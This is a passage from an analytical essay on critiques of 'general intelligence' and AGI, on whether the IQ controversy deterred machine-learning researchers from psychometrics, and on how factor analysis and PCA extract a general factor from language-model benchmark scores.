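- Designers should stop presenting scores as neutral indicators of intelligence, and should document the ethical risks in their choice of tasks, their standards of validity and the effects of their benchmark on later research.
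- Conferences should give ethics reviewers guidelines on the same three areas and publish lists of papers that handle them well.
- Funders and institutions should look for ways to give less popular approaches a fairer chance.

They also keep a role for neutrality, arguing that once researchers have settled the background questions, they should judge the results only by standards that help them find the truth. This concession matters for factor studies because values help determine which tasks go into a benchmark, but not whether scores on those tasks correlate.

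Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use "ethical values" to cover any view about which actions or outcomes are worth pursuing. In that sense, the design of a car crash test is value-laden too. Their argument is a good reason to document every benchmark, but no special reason to avoid the word "intelligence", because a benchmark of "capability" or "generality" would require all the same choices.

### From stating values to giving up AGI

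Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, applied the same approach to definitions of AGI. A definition may or may not require an AGI to act in the physical world, work like a human mind, or be able to question the goals people give it, and each choice favours some kinds of system over others. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. *Unsocial Intelligence* concludes that the people whom AI will affect should have a say in what it becomes, perhaps through citizens' assemblies.

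*Unsocial Intelligence* also criticises researchers for importing *g* into AI, on the grounds that factor analysis cannot establish a common cause in either people or machines. The objection is correct, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' 2021 paper is a poor example of the mistake. *Unsocial Intelligence* describes it as an attempt to find *g* in AI systems, when that paper's main proposal was a way to measure the generality of a single agent without relying on *g*. *Unsocial Intelligence* also describes a "deflationary" view that avoids the problem by treating *g* as shorthand for the correlations and making no claim about their cause.

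A year later, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li joined 14 co-authors in a more radical proposal, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025). They argue that the term "AGI" hides disagreement, encourages vague science and makes political choices look technical. They give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example of false neutrality. They also list eight things "generality" can mean in machine learning, from the variety of a system's tasks to the variety of its input data, and object that most papers never define it.

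They concede that they cannot rule out solving these problems with better definitions of AGI. But they argue that people like AGI as a goal largely because it offers the whole field a single vision, and they want the field to have many specific goals instead. They also expect "intelligence" and "generality" to attract hype however carefully researchers define them. They may well be right, but their argument is about what the field should aim for, and someone who accepted it could still want to know how broad existing systems' abilities are.

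### The charge that general intelligence is a racist concept

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), make the stronger claim in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Bender and Hanna, in *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an excerpt from the book, call the project of identifying general intelligence "inherently racist and ableist to its core". Their case has four premises and a conclusion:

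1. General intelligence has no accepted definition.
2. Nobody can measure it.
3. People have used the concept, and the tests that go with it, to justify racial, gender and class inequality for more than a century, and it cannot be separated from that use.
4. AGI and "superintelligence" rely on the same concept, a measurable quantity by which people and machines can be ranked.
5. So the pursuit of AGI is foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst.

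Bender (2026) repeats the central point, describing intelligence in humans as "an ill-defined concept, based on race science".

One premise of the argument is that intelligence has no accepted definition. *"The AI Con" Con*, a critical review of the book, objects that a thing can exist without an agreed definition, just as people know things even though philosophers have never agreed on what knowledge is. Krakauer points out that psychometrics does define general intelligence. Neither reply fully answers the premise, because an engineer needs a clear target, and the psychometric definition concerns correlations across many people and doesn't specify what a single machine would have to do. The premise therefore supports the call for more specific goals, but not the charge of racism.

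Bender and Hanna also go too far in saying that the Microsoft researchers who once took a definition from Gottfredson's 1994 statement "had no other source to cite", because Legg and Hutter had published a collection of definitions of intelligence in 2007.

**Impossible to measure.** In *Charles Murray is once again peddling junk science about race and IQ* (2017), the psychologists Turkheimer, Harden and Nisbett reject genetic explanations of racial gaps in IQ, but they accept the positive manifold and think that IQ tests reliably assess differences between individuals. They write that the tests can be useful "even if an essential inner g doesn't exist at all". Bender and Hanna could answer that whatever the tests measure, it isn't general intelligence. If they mean a single inner quality, psychologists have not settled whether it exists, and the premise that intelligence is impossible to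 measure is much narrower than it sounds.

The case against genetic explanations also depends on IQ scores measuring something, because it uses them as evidence. Turkheimer and colleagues point out that average American scores rose by 18 points between 1948 and 2002, that adoption from a poor family into a better-off one is associated with a gain of 12 to 18 points, and that the gap between Black and white Americans had shrunk from about 15 points to about 10.

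Nobody in this exchange denies that intelligence testing has racist origins. *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), an article about the obstacles to AGI, acknowledges that eugenicists used early intelligence tests to oppress marginalised groups, and adds that employers, educators and psychologists still use such measures. But a method's origins do not settle whether it works. Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to study racial inequality. The tests' origins are a reason to check them carefully, since people who wanted to find a hierarchy may have designed tests that would produce one.

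Bender and Hanna write that discussions of intelligence, in people or machines, "are race science all the way down". Whether that is true depends on what counts as race science. *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (2024) discusses research claiming that everyday racial categories are biologically meaningful and that gaps in test scores, income or crime are at least partly genetic. Correlations between tests don't imply either claim. Spearman's 1904 table would look the same if heredity had no effect on anyone's score, and Turkheimer and colleagues discuss intelligence at length while rejecting both claims.

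The same paper also defines race science more broadly, as any research that "can be utilized for scientific racism". IQ research fits this definition, but so would much of population genetics and even census data on income. Calling something race science in this sense therefore doesn't show that it is mistaken.

Turkheimer and colleagues also give a political reason not to reject the whole subject. They warn that if people with progressive values leave the science of human abilities, those who don't share those values will dominate it.

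**The same concept in AGI.** *Unsocial Intelligence* warns that sceptics risk treating AGI as a single idea, as this premise does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, denies that superintelligence has to be "general". Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI systems can have outstanding general intelligence, but they deny that all intelligent beings fit on one scale. Because *g* is not the same as generality, someone could abandon *g* and still ask how many different jobs a machine can do.

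### Do scores for models rank people?

A leaderboard of AI models ranks products. When one model outscores another, no group of people is ranked higher or lower, and a company that withdraws the weaker model does not wrong a social group. This is the best reply to the idea that AI evaluation inherits the faults of IQ testing, and it works well as long as evaluators compare models only with one another.

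Critics answer that asking whether a model has reached human level brings people back into the discussion. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult", and scores models from 0 to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI. The abilities include spatial scanning, which psychologists usually test by sight, so a blind professor might well score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose to score people or to deny that such a person has general intelligence. The charge of ableism still has some substance, because they have made one profile of education and ability the standard for humans in general.

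Comparisons with jobs raise a similar problem. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. This fraction is meant to measure what machines can do, but employers could easily take it as a measure of how many workers they no longer need.

Some models also classify people. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li worry that if a benchmark rewards sorting photographs by gender, developers will build systems that do so, and people may change how they look so that the systems classify them correctly.

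These are good reasons to say exactly who provided a human baseline, how they took the test and whether the test was suitable for them. Psychometricians have worked on such questions for decades, partly because of the IQ controversy. But a hospital can compare a model with radiologists at reading chest scans without ranking anyone by general intelligence. The objection also hardly applies to comparisons between models.

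According to Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna would rather talk about "automation" and say which human activity is being automated. This is clearer for a system with one purpose, but the list of activities would be very long for a model that writes software, translates and answers legal questions. It would also still make sense to ask whether models that are better at one of these activities are usually better at the others.

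### Gebru and Torres on the movement behind AGI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres are more concerned with the people who want to build AGI. In a 2024 paper they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their argument in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. All seven have close ties to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. The movements share many members, and some of their leading figures have made discriminatory remarks, supported Charles Murray's work or focused heavily on IQ. Billionaires linked to the movements have given tens of billions of dollars, much of it for AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that "many of the very same discriminatory attitudes that animated eugenicists" remain widespread among people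 building AGI.

Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* replies that each of these movements contains people with very different views, and that longtermist ideas rarely guide the daily decisions of people in Silicon Valley. The second point rests on its author's personal experience. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI do not hold these beliefs, but maintain that the beliefs still drive the race to build it. That is hard to establish, because a company might build general-purpose systems simply to make money. Bender and Hanna, who are otherwise close allies, write that most people in the field seem to be trying to get ahead in a crowded market. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about what motivates AGI's backers, that would not show whether a test of AI systems is valid.

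Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is better, and it does not depend on eugenics. Engineers test a product against a specification of what it is for. A system that is supposed to do anything has no such specification, so nobody can design tests that establish what people should and shouldn't use it for. They therefore want developers to build systems with well-defined purposes. An evaluator can still test a general-purpose model for one particular use, such as summarising medical records, but can't test it for uses nobody has thought of yet.

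This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify such a model as safe, but it also makes the statistical study of AI abilities more useful. Companies have already released general-purpose models, and people use them for things their developers never tested. Evaluators need to know whether results on some tasks reliably predict results on others, and therefore whether they can say something about those untested uses.

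## Whether the controversy discouraged machine-learning researchers

Spearman devised his methods to answer this kind of question about people, yet machine-learning researchers hardly used psychometric methods on AI systems before 2023. One possible explanation, the avoidance claim, is that the controversy over IQ and *g* put them off. If this is true, researchers would have used psychometric ideas earlier, more often or more openly without the controversy. Showing that they neglected psychology is not enough to establish this causal claim, because researchers often neglect other disciplines.

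If the controversy discouraged machine-learning researchers, some should have withdrawn psychometric terms after people objected to them, and some should give the controversy as their reason for avoiding psychometrics. Psychometric methods should also have reached machine learning late or under other names. But ignorance of psychology would also cause such delays and renaming, since a computer scientist who has never read Spearman can easily reinvent part of his work and call it something else. Researchers' stated reasons would be much better evidence. The absence of such statements is only slight evidence that the controversy had no such effect, because people who avoid a subject to stay out of trouble don't usually say so.

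### The definition in "Sparks"

The clearest withdrawal happened in 2023. That spring, a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that OpenAI's new language model, GPT-4, showed the first signs of general intelligence. According to Bender and Hanna, an early version took its definition of intelligence from Gottfredson's 1994 statement. They told Bubeck what else the statement contained and that Gottfredson had written it in defence of *The Bell Curve*. He and his co-authors then "quickly scrubbed the paper of the citation and of the associated definition". In a podcast recorded in December 2025, Hanna recalled that Bender had raised the matter on social media, and Bender said that the Microsoft team had not read the statement's second page (Hanna and Bender 2025).

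This account comes from the critics, and neither version quotes Bubeck giving a reason. Still, if the order of events is right, the objection almost certainly caused the change.

The change was small. The 1994 definition describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. It doesn't mention tests or correlations, so deleting it did not remove a psychometric method from the paper. Bubeck's team also kept "general intelligence" in the title.

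The episode could have had a wider effect if other researchers saw it and decided to avoid psychology altogether. Bender and Hanna complain that the paper's remaining definition has no references to psychology or cognitive neuroscience. This absence would be expected whether the people who wrote the paper had learned that such references could embarrass them or had only wanted a convenient definition in the first place.

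The same definition had caused no such trouble in 2007, when Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* printed it as a "common statement with 52 expert signatories". The paper also included one definition from *The Bell Curve* and another from Jensen, and did not comment on the politics of any of them. People in AI may have become more sensitive to the issue by 2023, or a paper about GPT-4 may have had far more readers than a list of 70-odd definitions.

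The "Sparks" episode did not create a lasting taboo against borrowing from psychometrics. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, is openly based on CHC theory. Its many contributors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, and their listed affiliations include an Institute for Applied Psychometrics. Hanna and Bender responded much as they had to "Sparks". Hanna pointed out that Cattell's Wikipedia article has a section on his views on race and eugenics and that Carroll signed the 1994 statement, and Bender joked, "Scratch an AGI definition, find a eugenicist." Researchers who borrow from psychometrics can therefore still expect this criticism.

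### Changed titles and other names

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, treat language models as test-takers and benchmarks as test items. They first posted the paper in July 2025 as "IQ Test for LLMs", with an analogy to IQ testing and a footnote on Spearman's *g*. The later version has no "IQ" in its title or introduction and describes the analogy with psychometrics as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". In it, they call each factor a "skill", by which they mean a dimension of a model's behaviour, not a psychological trait.

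The change of title may reflect fear of controversy, as the avoidance claim predicts, but the two versions alone can't show that. The later version still names psychometric theory as its inspiration, calls its method factor analysis and cites Spearman's 1904 paper when introducing it, which researchers trying to hide the method's origins would hardly have done. Maimon and colleagues give no reason for the new title, and there could be several innocent ones. For example, the old title described their results badly, because they found eight factors and an IQ is a single number. A reviewer may also have asked for a plainer title.

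Another paper changed its title before publication. In 2023 David Ilić posted a preprint reporting a "general intelligence factor" in language models. The next year he and Gignac published the research under a different title in *Intelligence*, the journal that Detterman used to edit. According to Krakauer, they concluded that benchmark results justify describing models in terms of achievement rather than intelligence. Readers of *Intelligence* are used to seeing *g* in print, so political embarrassment probably doesn't explain the more cautious wording. Ilić and Gignac seem to have had ordinary scientific doubts about what the benchmarks measured, and Maimon and colleagues may have had similar ones.

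The evidence is better that researchers used similar methods under different names. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two groups that tried to infer language models' underlying capabilities from benchmark scores. The social scientists used factor models from research on human abilities. The computer scientists started from scaling laws, which predict how a language model improves as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Among the computer scientists, Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce many benchmark scores to a few "capability" measures. Kearns argues that the two groups' mathematical models differ in only a few small assumptions.

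The avoidance claim predicts this neglect, but so does academic specialisation. Principal component analysis is a standard tool in machine learning, and researchers already usually forecast a model's performance with scaling laws. The neglect was also mutual. Kearns criticises the social scientists for ignoring scaling laws, with the result that their factors often reflect little more than model size. Fear of political controversy is not a plausible explanation for that omission.

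### Leaderboards

Krakauer was surprised that the AI field had neglected research on human intelligence, but did not mean this as a criticism and suggested no cause. Given the history of AI evaluation, a plausible cause is that the field already had its own way of testing.

Early AI researchers made large promises and had no agreed way of checking them. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe how failures of this kind left DARPA, the American defence agency that paid for much of the research, unsure whether the field was making progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted the Common Task Framework, in which researchers all worked on one narrow problem, such as recognising speech, using the same public data. Evaluators then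 scored their programs on unseen examples. Modern benchmarks add a public leaderboard to this framework.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) dates the start of the benchmarking framework slightly earlier, to the mid-1980s, and gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. It describes the framework as a response to an influential complaint that "glamour" and would-be theory had deceived the field, which should have been looking at actual performance. Researchers who had turned to benchmarks to get away from grand theories had reason to be wary of a general ability that couldn't be observed directly, whatever they thought about IQ.

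Other histories also emphasise money and practical needs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the first widely used machine-learning benchmarks to the late 1980s, when a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online and DARPA paid for TIMIT, a speech recognition benchmark. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Senior academics remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables and people showed off their work with toy demonstrations. They dated the rise of benchmarks in their own field to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some attributed it to methods arriving from statistics and machine learning, and others to the field's growth, which had made it impossible to track progress through personal contacts.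 One credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics".

The interviews were about how the field changed, not about IQ, so they don't rule out that the controversy had some influence. Although the field took up benchmarking within a decade of Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, DARPA's need to decide what to fund explains the change well enough, and none of these histories lists the IQ controversy as a cause.

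The habit also made psychometrics seem unnecessary. Suppose a researcher wants to know how accurately a program will recognise new photographs of the same kind as those in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are sufficient for this: the test photographs played no part in building the program, they are independent samples from the same source as the new ones, and there are enough of them. The researcher can then estimate the accuracy with ordinary statistics, without a theory of "visual ability" or evidence that it exists. Psychologists do need that kind of theory or evidence, because they want to interpret a test score as a sign of a trait they can't observe. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes this as the basic difference between the two traditions. Psychometricians typically assume that a trait causes the answers on a test,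 whereas benchmark designers want to rank models and are often content to average their scores.

*AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey by Hernández-Orallo, describes how machine-learning researchers normally used the collection of datasets that Aha had started. They picked a few datasets and a few rival algorithms, then ran statistical tests to see whether their own algorithm won. Most believed it was wrong even to average results from different datasets, because the scores were not comparable. This made a factor study difficult. Different papers tested different algorithms on different data, so there was no full table of scores to analyse, and the researchers doubted that a summary across tasks meant anything.

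Leaderboards are a weaker explanation for what happened after about 2020. By then companies and researchers were claiming that their models had general abilities, and a score on one narrow problem could not support those claims.

### Too few systems to compare

Factor analysis needs many test-takers who have all taken the same tests. For most of AI's history, no such group of AI systems existed. A chess program could not attempt a translation exercise, so a table of scores for chess programs and translation programs would have been mostly blank.

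Hernández-Orallo gave this as one of his reasons in 2014 when he tried to explain why AI researchers rarely tested for broad abilities. *AI Evaluation* lists three:

- Testing abilities is harder than testing performance on a task.
- Researchers must first decide what the ability is and which exercises require it, whereas a task comes already defined.
- There had not been many general AI systems, so testing on particular tasks had seemed sufficient.

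None of these reasons is political. Hernández-Orallo had spent years urging AI researchers to learn from psychometrics, and if colleagues had been rejecting his advice because of the field's history, this would have been an obvious place to say so. He also showed how narrow even the most versatile programs still were. Many programs that did well in a yearly competition to learn the rules of any board game could not have played Atari video games, and the best Atari programs could not have played the board games either.

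Large language models removed the obstacle, because one model can attempt almost any test that can be put into words. The HELM benchmark came out in November 2022 with scores for about 30 models on a common set of tasks. By June 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had posted the first factor analysis of language models' scores. A taboo strong enough to hold back the whole field would probably have delayed such a study by more than seven months.

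The timing of Burnell's study shows that factor analysis was soon applied to language models, but it is much weaker evidence of what machine-learning researchers would have done without outside help. Kearns classes the study as the work of social scientists, who were used to the method and had no reluctance to overcome.

GLUE arguably provided suitable data from 2018, when it began ranking models on a shared set of language tasks, but the first factor study came four or five years later. Developers usually trained a separate copy of a model for each GLUE task, so a row in the table often described several specialised models rather than one system that took every test. A researcher interested in psychometrics could still have analysed the table. Avoidance could therefore explain at most four or five years of delay for language models, and at least part of that delay was due to the lack of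 single systems that could take all the tests.

### Doubts about human tests

AI researchers who rejected IQ tests for machines usually explained why. *On the definition of a general learning system with user-defined operators* (2013) describes a field divided over whether IQ tests were suitable for machines. A key issue was whether the programs that passed could answer only one type of question. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), by Legg and Hutter, makes the same objection to Bringsjord and Schimanski's Psychometric AI, and adds that including more kinds of test would only bring back the question of which abilities to test.

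The small program from 2003 had already shown that they were right to worry. According to Hernández-Orallo's survey, the program's scores on 12 published IQ tests averaged 96, close to the human average, but ranged from 59 to 112.5 depending on whether the questions were among the few types it had code for. A person's scores would not normally vary so much from one IQ test to the next.

Hernández-Orallo added that most IQ tests assume the test-taker can read the instructions. Some also measure how quickly people choose between options, which correlates with intelligence in humans, but there is no reason to expect the same correlation in machines. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that when developers write a program to pass a human test, the developers are the ones solving the problems. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) raises similar doubts about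 giving language models personality questionnaires written for people, even though the models learned from human writing.

The technical objections are good enough to explain why researchers rejected these tests without a political motive, though it is hard to rule out that they were excuses for avoiding a disreputable subject. The same researchers kept the parts of psychometrics they found useful. Hernández-Orallo recommended item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. Chollet thought that using what psychologists had learned about designing tests was more promising than copying human tests, and wanted AI researchers to adopt some principles of psychometrics, such as standardisation, and discard others.

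More recently, Dhar and colleagues proposed dropping "intelligence". Their proposal fits the avoidance claim, but their reasons are conceptual and practical, not political. The controversy over general intelligence they mention is the one between Spearman and Thomson about how to explain the correlations.

Legg and Hutter's collection suggests another reason AI researchers neglected *g*. None of its 18 definitions of intelligence by AI researchers mentions mental tests or a general factor, and ten refer to a system's goals or ends. Several of the psychologists in the same collection do define intelligence by tests or by a general factor, including Jensen and Edwin Boring, who wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. AI researchers could have ignored *g* simply because psychologists used it to study differences between people, and it did not show how to build a system that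 worked.

### Open use of psychometrics and "IQ"

Some AI researchers used intelligence tests openly even at the height of the political dispute. In 1973, four years after Jensen's article, Allen Newell, a founder of AI, suggested building "a single program that would take a standard intelligence test". Bringsjord and Schimanski named Psychometric AI nine years after *The Bell Curve*. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015) reports a computer system's results on the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children. The researchers saw the test's commercial origin as an advantage, because many of the "IQ tests" in earlier AI research had come from puzzle books and lacked careful norms.

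Since 2023, borrowing from psychometrics has become much more common, and researchers do so openly. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) recommends weighing benchmark questions by difficulty, as psychometricians do, so that a few well-chosen questions can replace thousands. If a model gets a question of difficulty 0.6 right and one of difficulty 0.8 wrong, its ability probably lies between the two. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) applies psychologists' standards of reliability and validity to language models and traces the subject back to Evans's analogy program of 1964. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes a discipline of that name. It presents human psychometrics as a model for earning credibility as a science of measurement, through decades of refining concepts, debating validity and testing across cultures. It also warns against summarising a system in one number.

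The claim that the controversy drove machine-learning researchers away from psychometrics tends to blur two parts of the field. One is the set of methods for checking whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and the other is the theory of *g* and the practice of giving people IQ scores. Critics of "general intelligence" often want more of the first. On their podcast, Hanna and Bender objected that nobody can apply a test for people to machines without again establishing its construct validity, which is itself a psychometric concept. Hanna called herself ambivalent about psychometrics but said that its work on what survey answers mean was important. If the controversy has had any effect, it may have drawn machine-learning researchers towards questions of validity while making the general factor less attractive.

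Even the term "IQ" is common in public discussion of AI. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a paper mainly about AI and law, repeats a report from spring 2023 that ChatGPT had scored 155 on the verbal part of an IQ test. Early in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI seemed to him to be gaining about one standard deviation of IQ (15 points) a year, though he called this a "vibe" and not science. The head of the industry's most famous company would presumably have avoided the term if it were taboo there.

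These examples show that the controversy did not deter everyone, but they can't show how many researchers it did deter, because people who considered a factor study and decided against it published nothing to count. Company executives also have less to fear from a hostile reviewer than doctoral students do.

### What would settle the question

On the evidence so far, the controversy got a definition removed from at least one famous paper, but nobody has shown that it delayed the use of any method. Better evidence would not be especially hard to collect.

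Psychologists have been surveyed about self-censorship, but no comparable survey of machine-learning researchers appears to exist. In a study published in 2024, Clark and colleagues questioned 470 psychology faculty at 133 American universities about ten taboo conclusions. The one that respondents were most inclined to discourage others from studying was that genetic differences explain at least 10% of the racial differences in intelligence test scores. Respondents who believed it more strongly were also more afraid to say so, and this link was among the strongest in the study. Other psychologists declined to sign Gottfredson's statement for fear of the consequences. Both cases show that the controversy silences some psychologists, but the conclusion the survey respondents were avoiding concerns race and genes. A machine-learning researcher can look for a general factor in benchmark scores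 without taking any position on that, as many psychologists do when they study *g*.

Interviews like those in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* would be a good start. Interviewers could ask people who have analysed benchmark scores whether they knew the psychological literature, whether they considered using its terms, and why they did or did not use them. People who had never heard of factor analysis could not have avoided it for political reasons. Maimon and colleagues could explain why they changed their title, and Bubeck could say whether the complaint about the 1994 statement affected anything besides the definition. Some conferences publish their reviews, so researchers could check how often reviewers object to words such as "intelligence" or "IQ", and whether their objections are political or technical.

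An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could write two versions of a short paper with identical data and results. One would report a "general factor" and cite Spearman, and the other would report a "first principal component" and cite only machine-learning papers. Each version would go to a random half of a large group of reviewers. Lower marks for the first version would show that reviewers penalize the vocabulary, and their comments would help to show whether they do so because of its association with eugenics or because they doubt that human psychology applies to software. Equal marks would suggest that reviewers don't penalize the terms, although authors might still avoid them because they wrongly expect a hostile reception. Researchers could test for this by asking a separate group of authors to predict the marks.

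## How a general factor is computed from benchmark scores

Researchers often treat the first principal component and the general factor as the same thing, but they are calculated differently and explain different percentages of the variance in the same benchmark scores. Suppose, for example, that many language models have scores on four benchmarks, and that every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.6.

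### From scores to correlations

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each language model and a column for each benchmark. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks, running each task with three different prompts and averaging the results. Scores are often missing. More than half the cells in Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks were empty, so Krakauer calculated the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from the models that had both scores, requiring at least five. Kearns started with 4,576 models, enough to drop the 181 with incomplete results.

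The next step is to standardise the scores by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. On a benchmark with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 75 becomes 1.5. The correlation between two benchmarks is the average product of their standardised scores across models. Standardising makes benchmarks with different scales comparable, but it removes information about how high the scores were overall.

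Some researchers transform the scores first, because factor models assume linear relationships and percentages are compressed near the top and near the level of guessing. Apart from scaling constants, Kearns replaced each score B with log((B − c) / (1 − B)), where c is the score expected from guessing. On a test with four options per question, a rise from 85% to 95% then counts more than twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

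### Components and factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most across language models, then the next most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These sums are called components, and the variance of each is its eigenvalue. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. They add up to 4 because each of the four standardised benchmarks has a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 2.8/4, or 70%, of the variance. It weights all four benchmarks equally, so it ranks the models exactly as their average standardised score would.

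Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, points out that PCA is pure algebra and assumes nothing about how the scores came about. Factor analysis does make assumptions, which the following equation expresses:

x = Lf + e

- x is the list of one language model's standardised scores, one for each benchmark.
- f is the list of that model's positions on the unobserved factors. There are usually far fewer factors than benchmarks.
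- L is the table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor.
- e is the part of each score that the factors leave unexplained, whether it comes from an ability that only one benchmark needs or from plain error.

The most important assumption is that the entries in e are unrelated to the factors and to one another. Any correlation between two benchmarks must therefore come from the factors they share.

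With a single factor, as in Spearman's analysis, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.6, each loading must be √0.6, or about 0.77. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains 60% of the total variance and the other 40% is specific to individual benchmarks.

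PCA gives 70% because it makes no allowance for that specific part. As Kearns notes, it amounts to a factor model in which e is zero. The two methods treat the diagonal of the correlation matrix differently. PCA uses each benchmark's full variance of 1 there, while factor analysis uses only the part that the benchmark shares with the others. Nobody knows that part in advance, so principal axis factoring, the method that Maimon and colleagues chose, estimates it in repeated passes. The first pass starts with 1s on the diagonal and gives a shared part of 0.70, which is the PCA answer. With 0.70 on the diagonal, the next pass gives 0.625. Later passes give 0.606 and 0.602, and the figure settles at 0.6.

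The gap between principal component analysis and factor analysis shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows. With ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.6, the first component explains 64% of the variance, and with forty it explains 61%, while the factor explains 60% in both cases. The first component's share is therefore more inflated when there are fewer benchmarks. Krakauer compares a first component of 90%, from five benchmarks, with another study's 66% from factor analysis. If the five benchmarks correlated equally, 90% would correspond to a factor share of 87.5%, so the choice of method explains little of that difference.

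Some researchers, including Kearns, report a third percentage, which is how much of the *shared* variance a factor explains. In the example that figure is 100%, because the single factor accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. This adds to the confusion, since 60%, 70% and 100% can all describe the same four benchmarks.

It is less clear how much the choice between factor analysis and PCA matters in practice. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Across 13 models, the average of their factor scores correlated with the ratings at 0.73, and the PCA version at only 0.28. But a plain average of the task scores correlated at 0.86, so the comparison gives little reason to use factor analysis at all. Kearns used both methods to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. A factor model that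 also accounted for model size did better than PCA on 12 of 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

### How many factors to keep

The oldest common rule, Kaiser's, is to keep only components with eigenvalues above 1, since any other component explains no more variance than a single benchmark does. In the example, this leaves one component. However, the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, so the largest must be above 1 unless every correlation is zero, and even unrelated benchmarks correlate slightly by chance in a limited sample. With 20 models and four unrelated benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue would typically be around 1.5, and applying Kaiser's rule would produce a factor that did not exist.

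Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, deals with this. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables. An eigenvalue of 2.8 would pass easily. When Kearns applied the method to 19 tasks, five factors met this criterion.

Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, together with a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule does little to exclude noise in a table of 60 models by 44 tasks, since pure noise in a table that size typically gives more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, the largest about 3. All eight factors also reappeared, with only small changes, when Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models, which is better evidence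 for them.

### Rotation and names

Further work is needed only when there are two or more factors. Suppose that two of the four benchmarks test mathematics and two test reading. Benchmarks in the same subject correlate at 0.8, and each mathematics benchmark correlates with each reading benchmark at 0.5. The average correlation is still 0.6 and the first component still accounts for 70% of the variance, despite the two clusters. Kaiser's rule would miss the second cluster because the second eigenvalue is only 0.8.

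Two factors can reproduce these correlations exactly, and they can do so in more than one way:

| | Unrotated, factor 1 | Unrotated, factor 2 | Rotated, factor 1 | Rotated, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mathematics benchmark | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Each reading benchmark | 0.81 | −0.39 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

The unrotated solution has a general factor, plus a second factor that contrasts mathematics with reading. The rotated one has a mathematics factor and a reading factor, and nothing general. Both fit equally well. (Strictly, four benchmarks are too few to pin down two factors, since by Shalizi's count there are six correlations and seven free loadings. With more benchmarks of each kind, the loadings would be the same.)

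Researchers usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The popular varimax method favours loadings that are either large or close to zero, so here it would produce the rotated solution, which has no general factor. Other methods allow the factors to correlate. With these methods, the mathematics and reading factors would correlate at about 0.63, and a researcher could extract a general factor from that correlation, as psychologists do when they put *g* at the top of a hierarchy.

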